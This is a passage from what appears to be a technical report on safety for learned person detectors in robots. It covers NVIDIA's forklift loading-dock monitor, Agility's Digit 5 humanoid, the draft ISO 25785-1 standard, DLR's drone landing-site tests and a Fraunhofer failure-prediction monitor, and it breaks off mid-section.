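- images whose measurements fall outside the learned range, for example because a lamp has failed or the lighting has dimmed
- an object, fog or condensation on the lens, or loss of focus
- a lost connection that the monitor cannot restore
- corrupted video, for example from missing data packets

If a problem persists, the monitor sends a "sensor invalid" signal with a code for the cause. Blocked lenses, poor focus, abnormal light and out-of-distribution images all share one code, so an operator cannot tell from the code alone whether to clean a lens or replace a lamp. After a run of healthy images, the monitor sends "sensor valid". At start-up, it treats every camera as invalid until the camera's images pass its checks.

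NVIDIA's documentation gives no numerical limits for these checks, no detection rates and no false alarm rates. It also doesn't specify how long a problem must last before the monitor reports it. A buyer therefore cannot work out from it how dark the dock must get before the monitor reports a problem, or how long the forklift might keep working with its protection muted until then.

Another limitation is that the monitor's reference comes from the site's own cameras, although NVIDIA presents the monitor as a safeguard against conditions missing from the detector's training data. If a dock is always dim, the monitor accepts dim images as normal, even if the detector was trained mostly on bright ones. The monitor can also raise alarms about ordinary conditions that are missing from its reference. The sample command in NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* sets a learning period of 300 seconds, so a reference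 recorded at noon would not include dusk. A dock with daylight would need a longer recording or could get an alarm every evening.

The monitor checks lighting and camera condition, which would otherwise be assumed to be acceptable. As in the Fraunhofer hall, the detector can still miss a worker when both are acceptable.

### Switching the protection back on

The design's main strength is that when the system detects a problem, it can return the forklift to the onboard protection it uses everywhere else. That protection does not have to recognise people. A false alarm only slows loading, so an installer can make the monitor sensitive.

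For serious faults, the Safety Decision Maker also locks the system in this safe state. It keeps sending the unmute command and an error message until the forklift's controller sends a release request. An operator triggers the request by typing "release", but the program rejects it while the fault is still present. The operator should first confirm that the forklift is outside the trailer and the region, and that nobody is in either, because the program "cannot see the work area", according to NVIDIA's guide. The program that receives the commands also sends a release request automatically when it restarts, which unlocks the system without an operator if the fault has already cleared.

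NVIDIA's launch article says that the forklift's onboard protection comes back on when the monitor detects degraded camera conditions. The technical guides, however, list invalid signals from all safety-relevant cameras as a reason to lock the safe state, but not an invalid signal from one camera. In that case, the guides say the Safety Decision Maker should discard that camera's events. The table shows the responses that the guides and release notes describe for different situations while protection is muted.

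| What happens | Documented response |
|---|---|
| The detector finds a person in the region | Protection comes back on |
| All cameras become invalid | Protection comes back on and stays on until release |
| One of several cameras becomes invalid | The Safety Decision Maker discards events from that camera |
| A second monitor, which checks the detection software, reports a fault | The Safety Decision Maker logs new events but does not act on them |
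| The program that passes on events stops working | A software fault brings protection back on after about 250 seconds, at the shipped setting |
| The connection to the forklift's command receiver fails | The receiver raises a fault after about 55 seconds, at the default setting |
| The detector misses a person in a clear image | None |

The third and fourth rows show a weakness. Discarding a bad camera's events makes sense for "region clear", because the camera may have missed someone, but much less sense for "person in region", because even a foggy camera may be right about that. A safer rule would accept a report of a person from any camera and require a trusted camera only for reports that the region is clear. The same applies to stale events, since a person who crossed the tripwire two seconds ago is probably still in the trailer.

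The second monitor in the table is a preview feature, and NVIDIA states in its release notes that it must not be used to trigger a safe state. An integrator can leave it out. The 250 seconds in the next row is a maximum, because another check may detect the fault sooner, and NVIDIA recommends a lower setting where faster detection matters. But with the shipped value, a program can be stopped for more than four minutes before the fault is detected, and the absence of events during that time can also mean that the dock is empty.

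Integrators could close several of these gaps. NVIDIA's *Safety Decision Maker (SDM)* leaves the decision logic to them, so they could unmute the forklift whenever any camera becomes invalid. They could also make each mute command expire after a second or two unless the system renews it, so that protection would return after a broken connection even if no one detected the break.

### Tests in a simulated warehouse

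It is unsafe to send real workers in front of an unprotected forklift to test whether the system reacts, and NVIDIA's *Overview* of its test tool gives this as one reason for using simulation. A simulator provides the camera images and the true positions of the people and the forklift. The tool compares the actual mute or unmute state with the correct one 30 times a second.

The tool comes with five scenarios that use the same scene and cameras and differ only in how three simulated people move. NVIDIA's *Test Scenarios* includes one in which a person is always in the region and another in which a person stays on its edge. The scenarios are a good way to find errors in the decision logic, and the counter drift shows that such errors exist. They provide much less evidence of how the system would perform with real workers in unfamiliar clothing or at a dock with different lighting.

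NVIDIA also publishes the ranges it considers healthy. The software should report at least 95% of the times a person enters the region, usually with a delay of 600 to 800 milliseconds. Protection should be on in at least 95% of the samples where it ought to be, and switching it back on should take no more than a second. NVIDIA says these are guidelines for reading a test, not acceptance criteria or benchmark results. The documentation reports no measured results.

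The one-second delay is probably acceptable. The region in the simulated dock extends about 4.7 metres from the tripwire, according to the coordinates in NVIDIA's *Architecture*. A worker who enters at the far edge and walks at 1.6 metres a second, the limit in the Fraunhofer hall, needs almost three seconds to reach the trailer. After the delay, the forklift still has nearly two seconds to slow down, although someone who enters from the side may have a shorter path.

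The detection rate is a bigger concern. A test run can miss one entry in 20 and still count as healthy, while the example above allowed one miss in 42,000. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a person missed on entering the region may still be detected a few steps later. Even so, a system could meet all of NVIDIA's guidelines and still be far too unreliable to replace the forklift's own protection.

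### What TÜV Rheinland inspected

NVIDIA describes trailer loading as a "safety concept" that Germany's TÜV Rheinland has inspected. A safety concept sets out the hazards a system must control and the functions meant to control them. An inspection can find such a plan sound before the finished product exists.

The inspection does not establish how often the detector misses people, whether the current software carries out the plan correctly, or whether a particular dock is safe. It also does not certify the blueprint. NVIDIA's descriptions of the inspection do not give its scope or the criteria TÜV Rheinland applied. In June 2026, TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the IGX Thor computer and the Halos operating software for "certification readiness" in a separate inspection.

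NVIDIA also runs the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab. A robot maker can ask the lab to check whether its product integrates the Halos components correctly, as Agility is doing for its humanoid Digit. The lab issues an inspection certificate, which the maker takes to an outside body, such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, for final certification. The US accreditation board ANAB has accredited the lab as competent and impartial. But NVIDIA has a commercial interest in products that use its components, so the outside body's decision carries more weight.

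### What the dock makes possible

Much of the design depends on where it is installed. Each camera is fixed, so it can have its own reference, but the installer has to repeat the learning step after moving it. The region and the tripwire are coordinates in a file for that dock. Counting people at a single line can work because a trailer has one open end, whereas a side door would let someone in without changing the count.

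The design also assumes only one forklift is present. NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* warns that if several are in the area, the software may not reliably match its commands to the right forklift. A warehouse can enforce this limit through its traffic rules or the software that assigns jobs to forklifts.

Staff rules can help even more. If forbidding workers to enter a trailer during loading cuts entries from one a day to one a month, the tolerable miss rate in the example rises from one in 42,000 to about one in 1,400. Household cameras could watch a kitchen doorway in the same way, but residents may cross it dozens of times a day. At 50 crossings a day, the same limit would allow only one miss in about two million.

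## A warehouse humanoid without fences: Agility's Digit 5

Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics of Salem, Oregon, carries its sensors with it, whereas the cameras at NVIDIA's dock are fixed. It moves bins and parts for customers such as the logistics company GXO and the bearing maker Schaeffler. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, every Digit in the field has so far worked inside a "workcell", an area with barriers that keep staff out. On 15 September 2026 the company unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work without barriers.

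Barriers take up floor space. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, argues in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass walls.

A barrier also keeps people out of the robot's reach. When it is removed, the staff, lamps and floors stay the same, but a learned person detector has to monitor whether anyone is within reach.

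### What Agility has announced and what others have assessed

Digit 5 is nearly six feet (about 1.8 metres) tall, weighs 284 pounds (129 kilograms) and lifts up to 50 pounds, as Koetsier reports in *Agility Launches Digit 5* (2026). Vision sensors send data to an onboard NVIDIA IGX Thor, the processor used in the dock design, according to Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026). When the software detects a person, the robot can move out of the way, stand still or sit down. Lights and sounds warn people before it moves. Koetsier also mentions an independent safety controller.

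Agility gives few limits for its person detection. It designed the robot for industrial sites, and it defines "cooperative safety", its term for working without barriers, as sharing a space with people "at a safe distance". Its technical account does not specify that distance in metres, the range of lighting the detector can work in, or the smallest body it can find, so a customer could not use the account to define the detector's operating domain.

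Agility sets itself two principles for AI in safety functions. Developers should measure a model's performance and detect its failures, and they should monitor deployed robots for poor performance and unanticipated conditions. Monitoring a fleet could reveal, for example, that detection at one site has worsened since the owner changed the lamps. But a robot entering a dark aisle needs to recognise the problem within a fraction of a second, and Agility's account doesn't describe a monitor that does this.

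Outside assessments have mostly covered earlier models. Deploid, a robot directory, lists a November 2025 headline about an "OSHA-recognized" safety approval for Agility (OSHA is the US workplace safety regulator), ten months before Digit 5 appeared. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reports that the earlier robot's safety controller supports functions at performance level d. As with Omron's robots, that grade covers faults in the controls and does not cover failures to detect people.

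Agility appears to have published neither a certificate nor a miss rate for Digit 5, and inspections of the robot's NVIDIA hardware were still unfinished in June 2026. But Agility's interviewee in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* calls cooperative safety a hard problem that the company has solved. Agility co-founder Damion Shelton set a stricter test when he told US senators that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data" (*Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*, March 2026). Agility has not yet published such an argument for Digit 5.

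### Why a balancing robot cannot simply switch off

A standing Digit falls if someone cuts its power, unlike a wheeled truck, whose brakes hold it in place.

Agility's third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but a communication fault between the two made the robot fall, which was a new hazard. They later moved the controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest, whereas a category 0 stop cuts power immediately. According to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the category 1 stop lets Digit stop gently without falling over.

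The drawback of a category 1 stop is that the motors, joint sensors and balancing software must all work until the robot is at rest, and one of them may be the part that has failed. Agility says that the onboard controller steps in when the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision, but does not explain what keeps the robot upright in the meantime.

If Digit 5 fell, it could injure someone badly. The top of a rigid pole as tall as the robot would be moving at about 7 metres a second when it hit the floor. A robot whose legs fold would land more slowly, but 129 kilograms could still come down on anyone within about 2 metres. The table compares the robot's possible responses, assuming it stays put without power once it has sat down.

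| Response | What must keep working | Main danger to a person nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Cut power at once | Nothing | The robot falls on them |
| Stand still | Balance control and battery, for as long as it stands | A later fault makes it fall |
| Move away | Balance control, and detection in the new direction | It walks into someone else |
| Sit down, then cut power | Balance control until it is down | It comes down on someone very close, or blocks their way out |

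The McKinsey interview also mentions powering off parts of the robot. That could remove the danger from the arms while the legs keep the robot balanced, but it would not prevent a fall.

This complicates the response to a domain exit. Suppose half the lamps in an aisle fail and a monitor correctly reports that the detector is no longer reliable. NVIDIA's forklift would return to its onboard protection. Digit 5 would have to sit down or keep balancing without reliably knowing whether anyone is beside it, unless it has a second way to sense people in poor light. Sitting down slowly on the spot with the warning signals on is probably the best choice. An employer can make this safer by ordering staff to keep 2 metres away from a robot that is signalling.

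Sitting also takes time, so the robot has to detect people early. Agility has not said how long sitting takes, but suppose the system needs half a second to detect a worker and two seconds to sit. At 1.6 metres a second, the walking speed in the Fraunhofer hall, the worker covers 4 metres in that time. If the robot could fall on anyone within 2 metres, the system has to start detecting the worker from about 6 metres away. Standing still is quicker and may be enough when the robot is working properly. But Tangermann describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner, and in a real warehouse a corner can hide a worker until they are 2 or 3 metres away.

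In a report on future humanoid standards, IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, calls stability the "critical bottleneck" and considers it the area that most urgently needs performance measures and ways to validate safety.

### A standard that is due after the robot

No published ISO safety standard covers balancing robots in industry. *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a notice from the British trade body MTA about the proposal to write one, describes the gaps in existing standards. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, the standard for industrial robots omits the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, does not cover industrial sites. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

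Work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a member of the working group. That timetable would end in mid-2028, though Automation World's article allows up to four years. By June 2026, ISO had a committee draft under review, with a wider round of comments and voting still to come. European adoption has run in parallel since January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

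Agility had earlier promised a cooperatively safe humanoid in 2026. It now expects to supply early-access customers in the first half of 2027 and everyone else by the end of that year, according to secwatch.observer's *Agility Robotics-Churchill XI SPAC set to close Nov 4* (2026), a summary of a stock-market filing. The company projects about 800 Digit 5 robots in 2027, as Crowe reports in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (2026). If Agility's timetable and the standard's both hold, all of these robots will start work before the standard exists. Agility is helping to write the standard. It has more experience than most companies of running such robots, and also a commercial interest in what the standard requires.

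The current draft is only Part 1, which covers the robot. Part 2 will cover its integration into a workplace. Lamps, aisles and staff rules mostly belong to integration, so customers may wait longest for guidance on the conditions a person detector depends on.

The draft of ISO 25785-1 defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access, and it does not cover household robots. ISO is also drafting a document on requirements common to industrial and service robots, where it describes service robots as usable by people of "any age or ability". Digit 5 could use the same legs and balancing software elsewhere, but ISO 25785-1 would cover it only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public.

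### What remains without the barrier

The table compares a Digit in a workcell with a Digit 5 in the open part of the same warehouse. Agility has published no such list, so the entries are judgements about a well-run site.

| Condition | Digit in a workcell | Digit 5 on the open floor |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to people | Enforced by the barrier | Monitored by the person detector |
| Directions of approach | Enforced: only through the cell's entrance | Assumed: from any aisle, from behind, round a corner |
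| Who is on site | Enforced: trained adults | Enforced: trained adults |
| Staff behaviour | Enforced by the employer's rules, mainly "stay out" | Enforced in part: many more people have more rules to remember |
| Lighting | Enforced in one small area | Enforced if the employer maintains lamps across the whole site |
| Floor and layout | Enforced after a survey of the cell | Enforced in part: a site survey covers the building, but people leave pallets in aisles |

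The factory still controls most conditions, but it has lost the two that made person detection unnecessary. The remaining conditions only make detection easier. Even trained adults in good light kneel and bend, which makes them harder to detect.

Sensors fixed to the building could restore some knowledge of where people are coming from. Agility's partnership with FORT Robotics, described in Koetsier's *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (2026), includes a handheld stop control and systems that extend the robot's safety sensing beyond its own sensors. A fixed sensor at a blind corner could detect a worker before the robot's cameras have a clear view. As at NVIDIA's dock, someone would have to survey the site and maintain the sensors.

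### Does the route to the home run through industry?

In the Claims Journal article, Diez said Agility expects to reach homes by way of industrial work. *Built for the Real World* puts factories and warehouses first because Agility can check its assumptions about the people and spaces there. The back rooms of hospitals and shops, where trained employees also work, come next. Counter service, retail sales floors and homes come last, and Agility acknowledges that they will need far more advanced technology and stronger evidence of safety.

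The best argument for this route is that it can supply many hours of operation. Level d requires dangerous failures to be rarer than one in a million hours, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. Koetsier reports that Digit 5 can work 20 hours a day with fast charging, so 800 robots would accumulate 3 million hours in a little over six months. It would take 8,000 household robots working two hours a day to accumulate as many hours in that time. The hours count as evidence about detection only if something other than the detector, such as site cameras, records the people it misses.

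Agility's existing record is much weaker evidence. Digits have logged more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites. Even if no dangerous failures occurred in that time, the record would only show that the failure rate is below about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, and that bound is more than four times the limit for level b. All of those robots also worked behind barriers, so their hours show almost nothing about how well Digit 5 detects people.

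Some evidence from warehouses would carry over to homes. Motors and safety controllers fail for much the same reasons in both places. Thousands of controlled stops would show whether the robot can sit down reliably, although a flat concrete floor is easier than a rug with toys on it. Recordings of adults kneeling, bending or carrying boxes would also help, because adults do these things at home.

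Evidence about children would have to come from elsewhere. In Koetsier's *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages* (2026), Erikk Cass of iMerit contrasts controlled factories with homes full of children, pets, clutter and changing light. iMerit sells data services, so it gains if robot makers believe they need more data, but ISO's proposed scopes make a similar distinction.

A low injury rate in warehouses could also be misleading, because trained workers protect themselves. If workers hear the warning sound and step aside in nine out of ten cases where the detector has missed them, the injury record reflects only a tenth of the misses. A toddler may not understand the sound, or may walk towards it out of curiosity, so a robot with the same detector and miss rate could hit toddlers ten times as often as it hits workers.

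A home robot's maker would therefore learn more from the later stages on Agility's route than from the warehouse. Shops have children, pushchairs and untrained customers, and they also have staff who can record near misses and close an aisle. Some household conditions would still go untested, such as people crawling in the dark or sleeping on the floor.

Distance is a harder problem. Agility's definition of cooperative safety relies on a safe distance, which was about 6 metres in the example above. Many living rooms are less than 6 metres across, so a robot following the same rule would sit down whenever someone came in. A useful home robot has to be safe within arm's reach of people, and hours spent keeping away from warehouse staff provide little evidence that it would be.

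## Checking the domain with instruments: DLR's landing-site person detector

DLR, the German Aerospace Center, has tested a person detector and a domain monitor together on a drone. Fraunhofer, NVIDIA and Agility have published no such test. DLR's detector is meant to let an air taxi check its landing site for people before it lands. If anyone is there, the aircraft has to abort the landing and perhaps fly to another site.

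Torens and colleagues flew the tests in October 2022 at a DLR test centre near Cochstedt and published the results in September 2025. They used a six-rotor drone in place of the air taxi and mannequins in place of people. Much of the monitoring relies on readings that a household robot could also take, such as its speed and the brightness of its camera images, even though a landing site has little in common with a living room.

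### Two sets of limits

The team wrote one set of limits for the aircraft and a narrower set for the detector, following EASA's distinction between the whole system and its learned component.

| Condition | Aircraft | Detector | How the drone checks the detector's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | GPS and a terrain map |
| Speed | Up to 15 m/s | Up to 10 m/s | Flight controller |
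| Camera angle | Within 45° | Within 10° | Tilt sensors in the flight controller |
| Area | Cochstedt airfield | Four overlapping geofences on the airfield | GPS |
| Light and weather | Daylight, good weather | Limits on image properties | Calculations on each image |

The detector's limits come from the available training images and engineering judgement. Height matters because people fill fewer pixels when the drone is higher. The team allowed speeds of up to 10 metres a second because it regularly flies that fast and its first tests gave clear images. The camera points straight down, and an early estimate was that it tilts by up to 10 degrees when the drone speeds up or brakes. Virtual boundaries on a map, called geofences, keep the drone over the airfield's uniform background and away from trees, streets and cars, which would make detection harder.

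The limits are independent of each other, although height and speed interact. At the same speed, the ground moves across the image 2.5 times as fast at a height of 20 metres as at 50, so motion blur is worse at lower heights. A speed limit that rose with height would probably suit the detector better.

The detector's domain also ends 20 metres above the ground, so it doesn't cover the last part of a landing. If an air taxi descends those 20 metres at 1 metre a second, someone moving at 1.6 metres a second can walk 32 metres and reach a site that was empty at the last valid check.

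In *Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain*, Torens, Schirmer and Durak propose using several detectors, one for heights of 0 to 20 metres, another for 20 to 50 and a third for 40 to 60. A small program works out which heights and speeds the aircraft could reach in the next step, then switches on enough detectors so that at least one will be inside its domain, if any can be. So far this is a worked example, with flight tests still to come. The example also has a gap. The low detector is valid only up to 5 metres a second, so an aircraft that drops below 20 metres at 8 metres a second has no valid detector until it slows down.

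Instruments have operating domains too. In the same example, a laser altimeter works up to 30 metres and a GPS altimeter works from 15 metres upward. The program needs the height to select which altimeter to use, and it can switch between them at 15 to 30 metres, where both readings are valid.

### Four numbers from each image

Height and speed describe the flight but reveal nothing about a dirty lens. A second monitor therefore calculates four numbers from each image, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

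- Brightness is the average grey value of the pixels. Very low or high values suggest a badly exposed image.
- Saturation is the average strength of the colours, which haze reduces.
- Entropy measures how evenly the pixels are spread over 256 grey levels, and the team uses it as a substitute for contrast. If p(i) is the share of pixels at level i, entropy is −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), divided by its maximum of 8. A completely uniform image scores 0.
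- The edge measure is the share of pixels at which brightness changes sharply. Blur lowers it.

The monitor checks these numbers in two ways. It uses fixed limits to reject extreme images, such as very dark ones. It also compares each image with the training images. For each of the four properties, the team fits a beta distribution, a smooth curve for values between 0 and 1, to the training values, then sets a cut-off where training images become too rare for the detector to be trusted.

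An image can also have four ordinary values in an unusual combination, such as high brightness with very few edges. The team detects such images using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image is from the average training image, accounting for how the four properties vary together. A stricter cut-off should leave fewer detection errors but makes the detector unavailable more often. The team does not publish its cut-offs.

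### One image, from camera to pilot

Suppose the drone is flying at 4 metres a second with its camera 3 degrees off vertical, and a mannequin is standing on the landing site. The detector draws a box around the mannequin in the camera image, and the image monitor calculates its four numbers from the same image.

Meanwhile, the flight controller sends the drone's position, speed and tilt to the other monitor. GPS gives height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, so the software subtracts the elevation of the ground, taken from a terrain map. If GPS gives 215 metres and the map gives 180, the drone is 35 metres above the ground. In this example, all the readings are within the detector's limits.

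A program called the safety switch treats the detector's output as trustworthy only if both monitors' checks pass. An operator on the ground receives the image with the boxes and the monitors' results drawn on it. If the drone speeds up to 12 metres a second, the speed check fails and the switch no longer treats the output as trustworthy, even if the box is still in the right place. A warning light then comes on, and a counter shows how many images fell outside the domain in the last 30 seconds. The pilot, who can always see the camera image, decides whether to continue.

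The team has not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot, so the pilot is the fallback. An automatic version would have to cope with readings that hover around a limit. For example, gusts could repeatedly push the speed above and below 10 metres a second, turning the detector off and on. Torens and colleagues suggest adding warning levels before the limit to give the pilot time to react.

False alarms are a bigger problem in the air than on the ground, where a household robot on wheels can usually just stop. An air taxi can hover and check again, ask a pilot for help or fly to another site, but repeated false alarms could exhaust these options.

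### What the flights measured

The drone flew the same route twelve times with different settings. Six of the flights were deliberately set outside the detector's limits: one at 80 metres, one at 10 metres, two at 15 metres a second and two with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. These settings were all within the aircraft's limits, so a monitor that checked only the aircraft's limits would not have raised an alarm.

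The camera recorded 6,993 images. The team labelled a random 587 of them, containing 684 objects, and compared the detector's scores on all 587 with its scores on the images inside its limits. Precision in this table is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real target.

| Score | All labelled images | Images within the detector's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Precision | 0.74 | 0.96 |

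The team gives no separate recall for images outside the limits, but the two recall figures constrain what it could be. At most 59% of the mannequins can have been in images within the limits, because a larger share would have put overall recall above 0.51. If exactly half were, the detector found only about 15% of the mannequins in images outside the limits.

This is good evidence that the limits separate easier images from harder ones, but weaker evidence for their exact values. No flight was planned for heights between 50 and 80 metres, so a limit of 60 metres might have worked as well. The size of the improvement also depends on the test plan, since half the flights were outside the limits, most of them far outside.

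To get the second column, the team left out images taken at the wrong height, speed or camera angle. The scores do not measure how well the monitors perform, and the team does not report how often each monitor raised an alarm, how many alarms were false or how many domain exits went undetected.

This may matter little for height and speed, because the instruments are reliable, but the camera angle is less certain. A drone flying steadily at 5 metres a second does not tilt by 45 degrees, so the team presumably turned the camera on its mounting. The monitor calculates the camera angle from the tilt of the aircraft, which would have stayed nearly level. Unless the tilt sensor turned with the camera or someone entered the new mounting angle, the monitor would have treated the camera as pointing straight down.

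The published results show that the position checks worked. The geofence monitor correctly tracked the drone from one area to the next. Another check compared the drone's position with its planned route and detected a departure only after the last waypoint, on the way home. A timer showed that the drone reached one waypoint late and never came close enough to the last one.

Even within its limits, the detector missed about one mannequin in eight. It was YOLOv7-tiny, a small design from around 2021–22, and a current detector would probably do better. Torens and colleagues point out that a drone could hover for a few seconds and check up to 15 images a second. As in the Fraunhofer hall, extra images help less when misses persist from one image to the next.

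The use of mannequins also limits the evidence. The team used them to avoid flying the drone over people, and from the air the mannequins look much like people. But each one stood upright on a base plate, so the flights did not test whether the detector finds people who are lying, crouching or moving. The labelled images also show the same mannequins repeatedly, in only two arrangements. The training data included images from earlier flights with a similar purpose, and if these showed the same mannequins, the scores overstate how well the detector finds unfamiliar people.

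### Image statistics recognise bad conditions better than errors

On the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate blur. Brightness, saturation and entropy barely changed, but the edge measure was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it. Any cut-off between those values would have separated the two sets of images.

Three layers of tape cause severe blur, and the airfield's uniform background makes the edge measure easier to interpret. In a home, a clean camera facing a blank wall would also record few edges, possibly fewer than a camera with a slightly smeared lens in a cluttered playroom.

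*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* supplies some of the figures missing from DLR's tests. The researchers rebuilt the four image checks, without the Mahalanobis distance, for a program that detects runways in computer-generated views from a landing aircraft. They tested it on 2,212 images of 79 runways that were not in the training data, and then on artificially degraded copies of those images. An image counts as an error if the program misses the runway or draws a box in the wrong place. The percentages in the last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

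| Test images | Images with an error | Share of errors the checks caught | Share of all images the checks rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not degraded | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 40% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 95% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 19% |
| Heavy frosted blur | 41% | 70% | 72% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 100% |

In every row, the last two columns are nearly equal, so rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about as many errors. Within any one condition, the checks therefore barely help to identify the images in which the detector fails. They can detect that heavy fog or a badly focused lens has made images abnormal, which is useful because errors become more common then. But medium frosted blur nearly doubled the number of errors without making the checks reject more images.

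The first row also suggests a problem for homes. The researchers give 1% as an example of how much training data to cut off for each property, yet the checks rejected 19% of the normal test images. New runways probably looked different enough from the training ones to trigger alarms. Every customer's home would also be new to a household robot. Letting the robot learn what is normal in each home would reduce these alarms, but it would then accept permanently poor light, as NVIDIA's monitor does.

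### Conditions that need recognition

DLR's written domain for its person detector sets no limits on people, while Fraunhofer's at least includes body measurements and walking speed. A child could be lying under a grey blanket on the landing site while the drone hovers at 35 metres. Height, speed, camera angle and position would all be within the limits, and a small blanket would hardly change the average brightness of the image. If the detector missed the child, the safety switch would pass on "no person" as a trustworthy result.

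Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain that staying inside a written domain is not enough, because a learned component can have gaps there. The training data may have contained too few examples of something, or training may have failed to teach it properly. Their example is a rare traffic sign that appears in only a few training images. An altimeter can show that a drone has left its height range, but it cannot show that the detector was trained on few images of people under blankets.

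A maker could add "no children" or "nobody under a blanket" to the written domain. The robot would then need to check these conditions, most obviously with another detector, which can also miss people. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* tested this kind of solution for cars but left pedestrians out of its own image collection, partly because specialised detectors already handle them well. That reasoning would be circular for a household robot, because its specialised person detector is the component that needs checking.

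Other sensors only partly avoid the problem. A pressure mat can register 12 kilograms and a thermal camera can register warmth, but a program still has to classify the source as a toddler or a dog. With a radio-tagged wristband, an instrument could measure whether the child is present, but only if the child wears it, and visiting children usually would not.

*Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) makes a more general version of this argument. Simple sensor checks work for physical limits such as temperature, because engineers can build components to operate within them. But a learned component's actual domain differs from the one people write down, so relying too heavily on the written version creates false confidence. Ryan and McDermid propose probing the trained model to find where it fails and designing safeguards for those failures, although they are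 unsure how feasible this is.

A household robot's instruments can monitor speed, tilt, position and light about as well as those on DLR's drone did. But "no children present" remains an assumption unless a second detector can find the children that the first one misses.

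## Predicting missed people from the camera image

A monitor can be useful if it recognises images in which the detector has probably missed someone, so that the robot can slow down or stop. It doesn't have to find the missed person. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) present such a monitor in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*. They work at Fraunhofer institutes in Berlin and Karlsruhe, not at the one responsible for the production hall.

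### Comparing two descriptions of one image

The detector is YOLOv8l, from the same family as the one on DLR's drone. While processing an image, it computes large grids of numbers, called features, that encode edges, textures and shapes. The monitor compares these features with the output of DINO, a general vision model that was trained on unlabelled images and reduces any image to a list of 768 numbers. The two descriptions should agree when the detector has processed the image well.

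Suppose a camera image shows a woman in a kitchen and a child half hidden by a chair, and the detector draws a box only around the woman. The monitor then works as follows:

1. It collects the detector's features at three scales, from an 80 by 80 grid for small objects to a 20 by 20 grid for large ones, along with DINO's list for the same image.
2. It merges the three grids and mixes in information from DINO's list.
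3. One small network condenses the merged features into 64 numbers, and another condenses DINO's list into 64 numbers. Each set of 64 defines an arrow in a 64-dimensional space.
4. It calculates the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
5. It accepts the image if the cosine is above 0.843, which means an angle of less than about 32.5 degrees. Otherwise it rejects the image.

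The monitor should reject the kitchen image. It accepts or rejects each image as a whole and gives no location, so the robot can stop but cannot steer away from the child.

The team left both large models unchanged and trained only the parts that connect them. To produce the labels, they ran the detector on photographs that already had hand-drawn boxes around people. They labelled an image "unsafe" if at least one person had no matching box from the detector, and "safe" otherwise. A detector's box matches if its confidence score is at least 0.5 and the area it shares with the drawn box is at least half the area that the two boxes cover together. Training turned the arrows towards each other for safe images and apart for unsafe ones.

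These labels are stricter than a robot needs. They mark an image as unsafe if the detector misses one tiny spectator at the back of a stadium, or if it places a box badly, even though a robot would still stop for a badly placed box.

### Results on ordinary and unusual images

The photographs come from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. The team used 64,115 images with people in them, 90% for training and 10% for setting the threshold so that the monitor would reject 5% of safe images. They then tested the monitor on another 2,693 images containing 10,777 people.

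They also tested it on COCO-O, which has six sets of unusual images: cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos, and scenes in rain, snow or fog. Only the weather set resembles what a robot's camera is likely to record. The table gives the percentage of people that the detector found in the images each monitor accepted.

| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Rain, snow or fog | Average of the six unusual sets |
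|---|---|---|---|
| None: accept every image | 64.3 | 66.1 | 29.1 |
| The team's monitor | 84.5 | 71.4 | 34.2 |
| Trained on the same labels, but with DINO's list only | 69.1 | 65.2 | 30.0 |
| KNN: distance to similar training images | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| ViM: features that vary in unusual directions | 65.5 | 67.3 | 32.4 |
| GRAM: unusual correlations between features | 65.4 | 67.8 | 29.8 |

The monitor works on ordinary photographs but helps much less in bad weather, where the detector still missed 28.6% of the people in images the monitor accepted. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both ordinary and novel images, but its results show 34.2% for the novel ones.

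The comparison of angles seems to contribute little. When the team replaced it with an ordinary classifier that used the same features, the result fell only from 84.5% to 83.7%. Replacing DINO with other general models also made almost no difference. The detector's features matter more, since DINO's list alone gave 69.1%. The team did not test a monitor with the same labels and only the detector's features, so it is unclear how much the second model adds.

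### Of 1,000 images with a missed person

Zimmermann and colleagues do not report what share of the unsafe images their monitor rejected, but their other figures allow two estimates.

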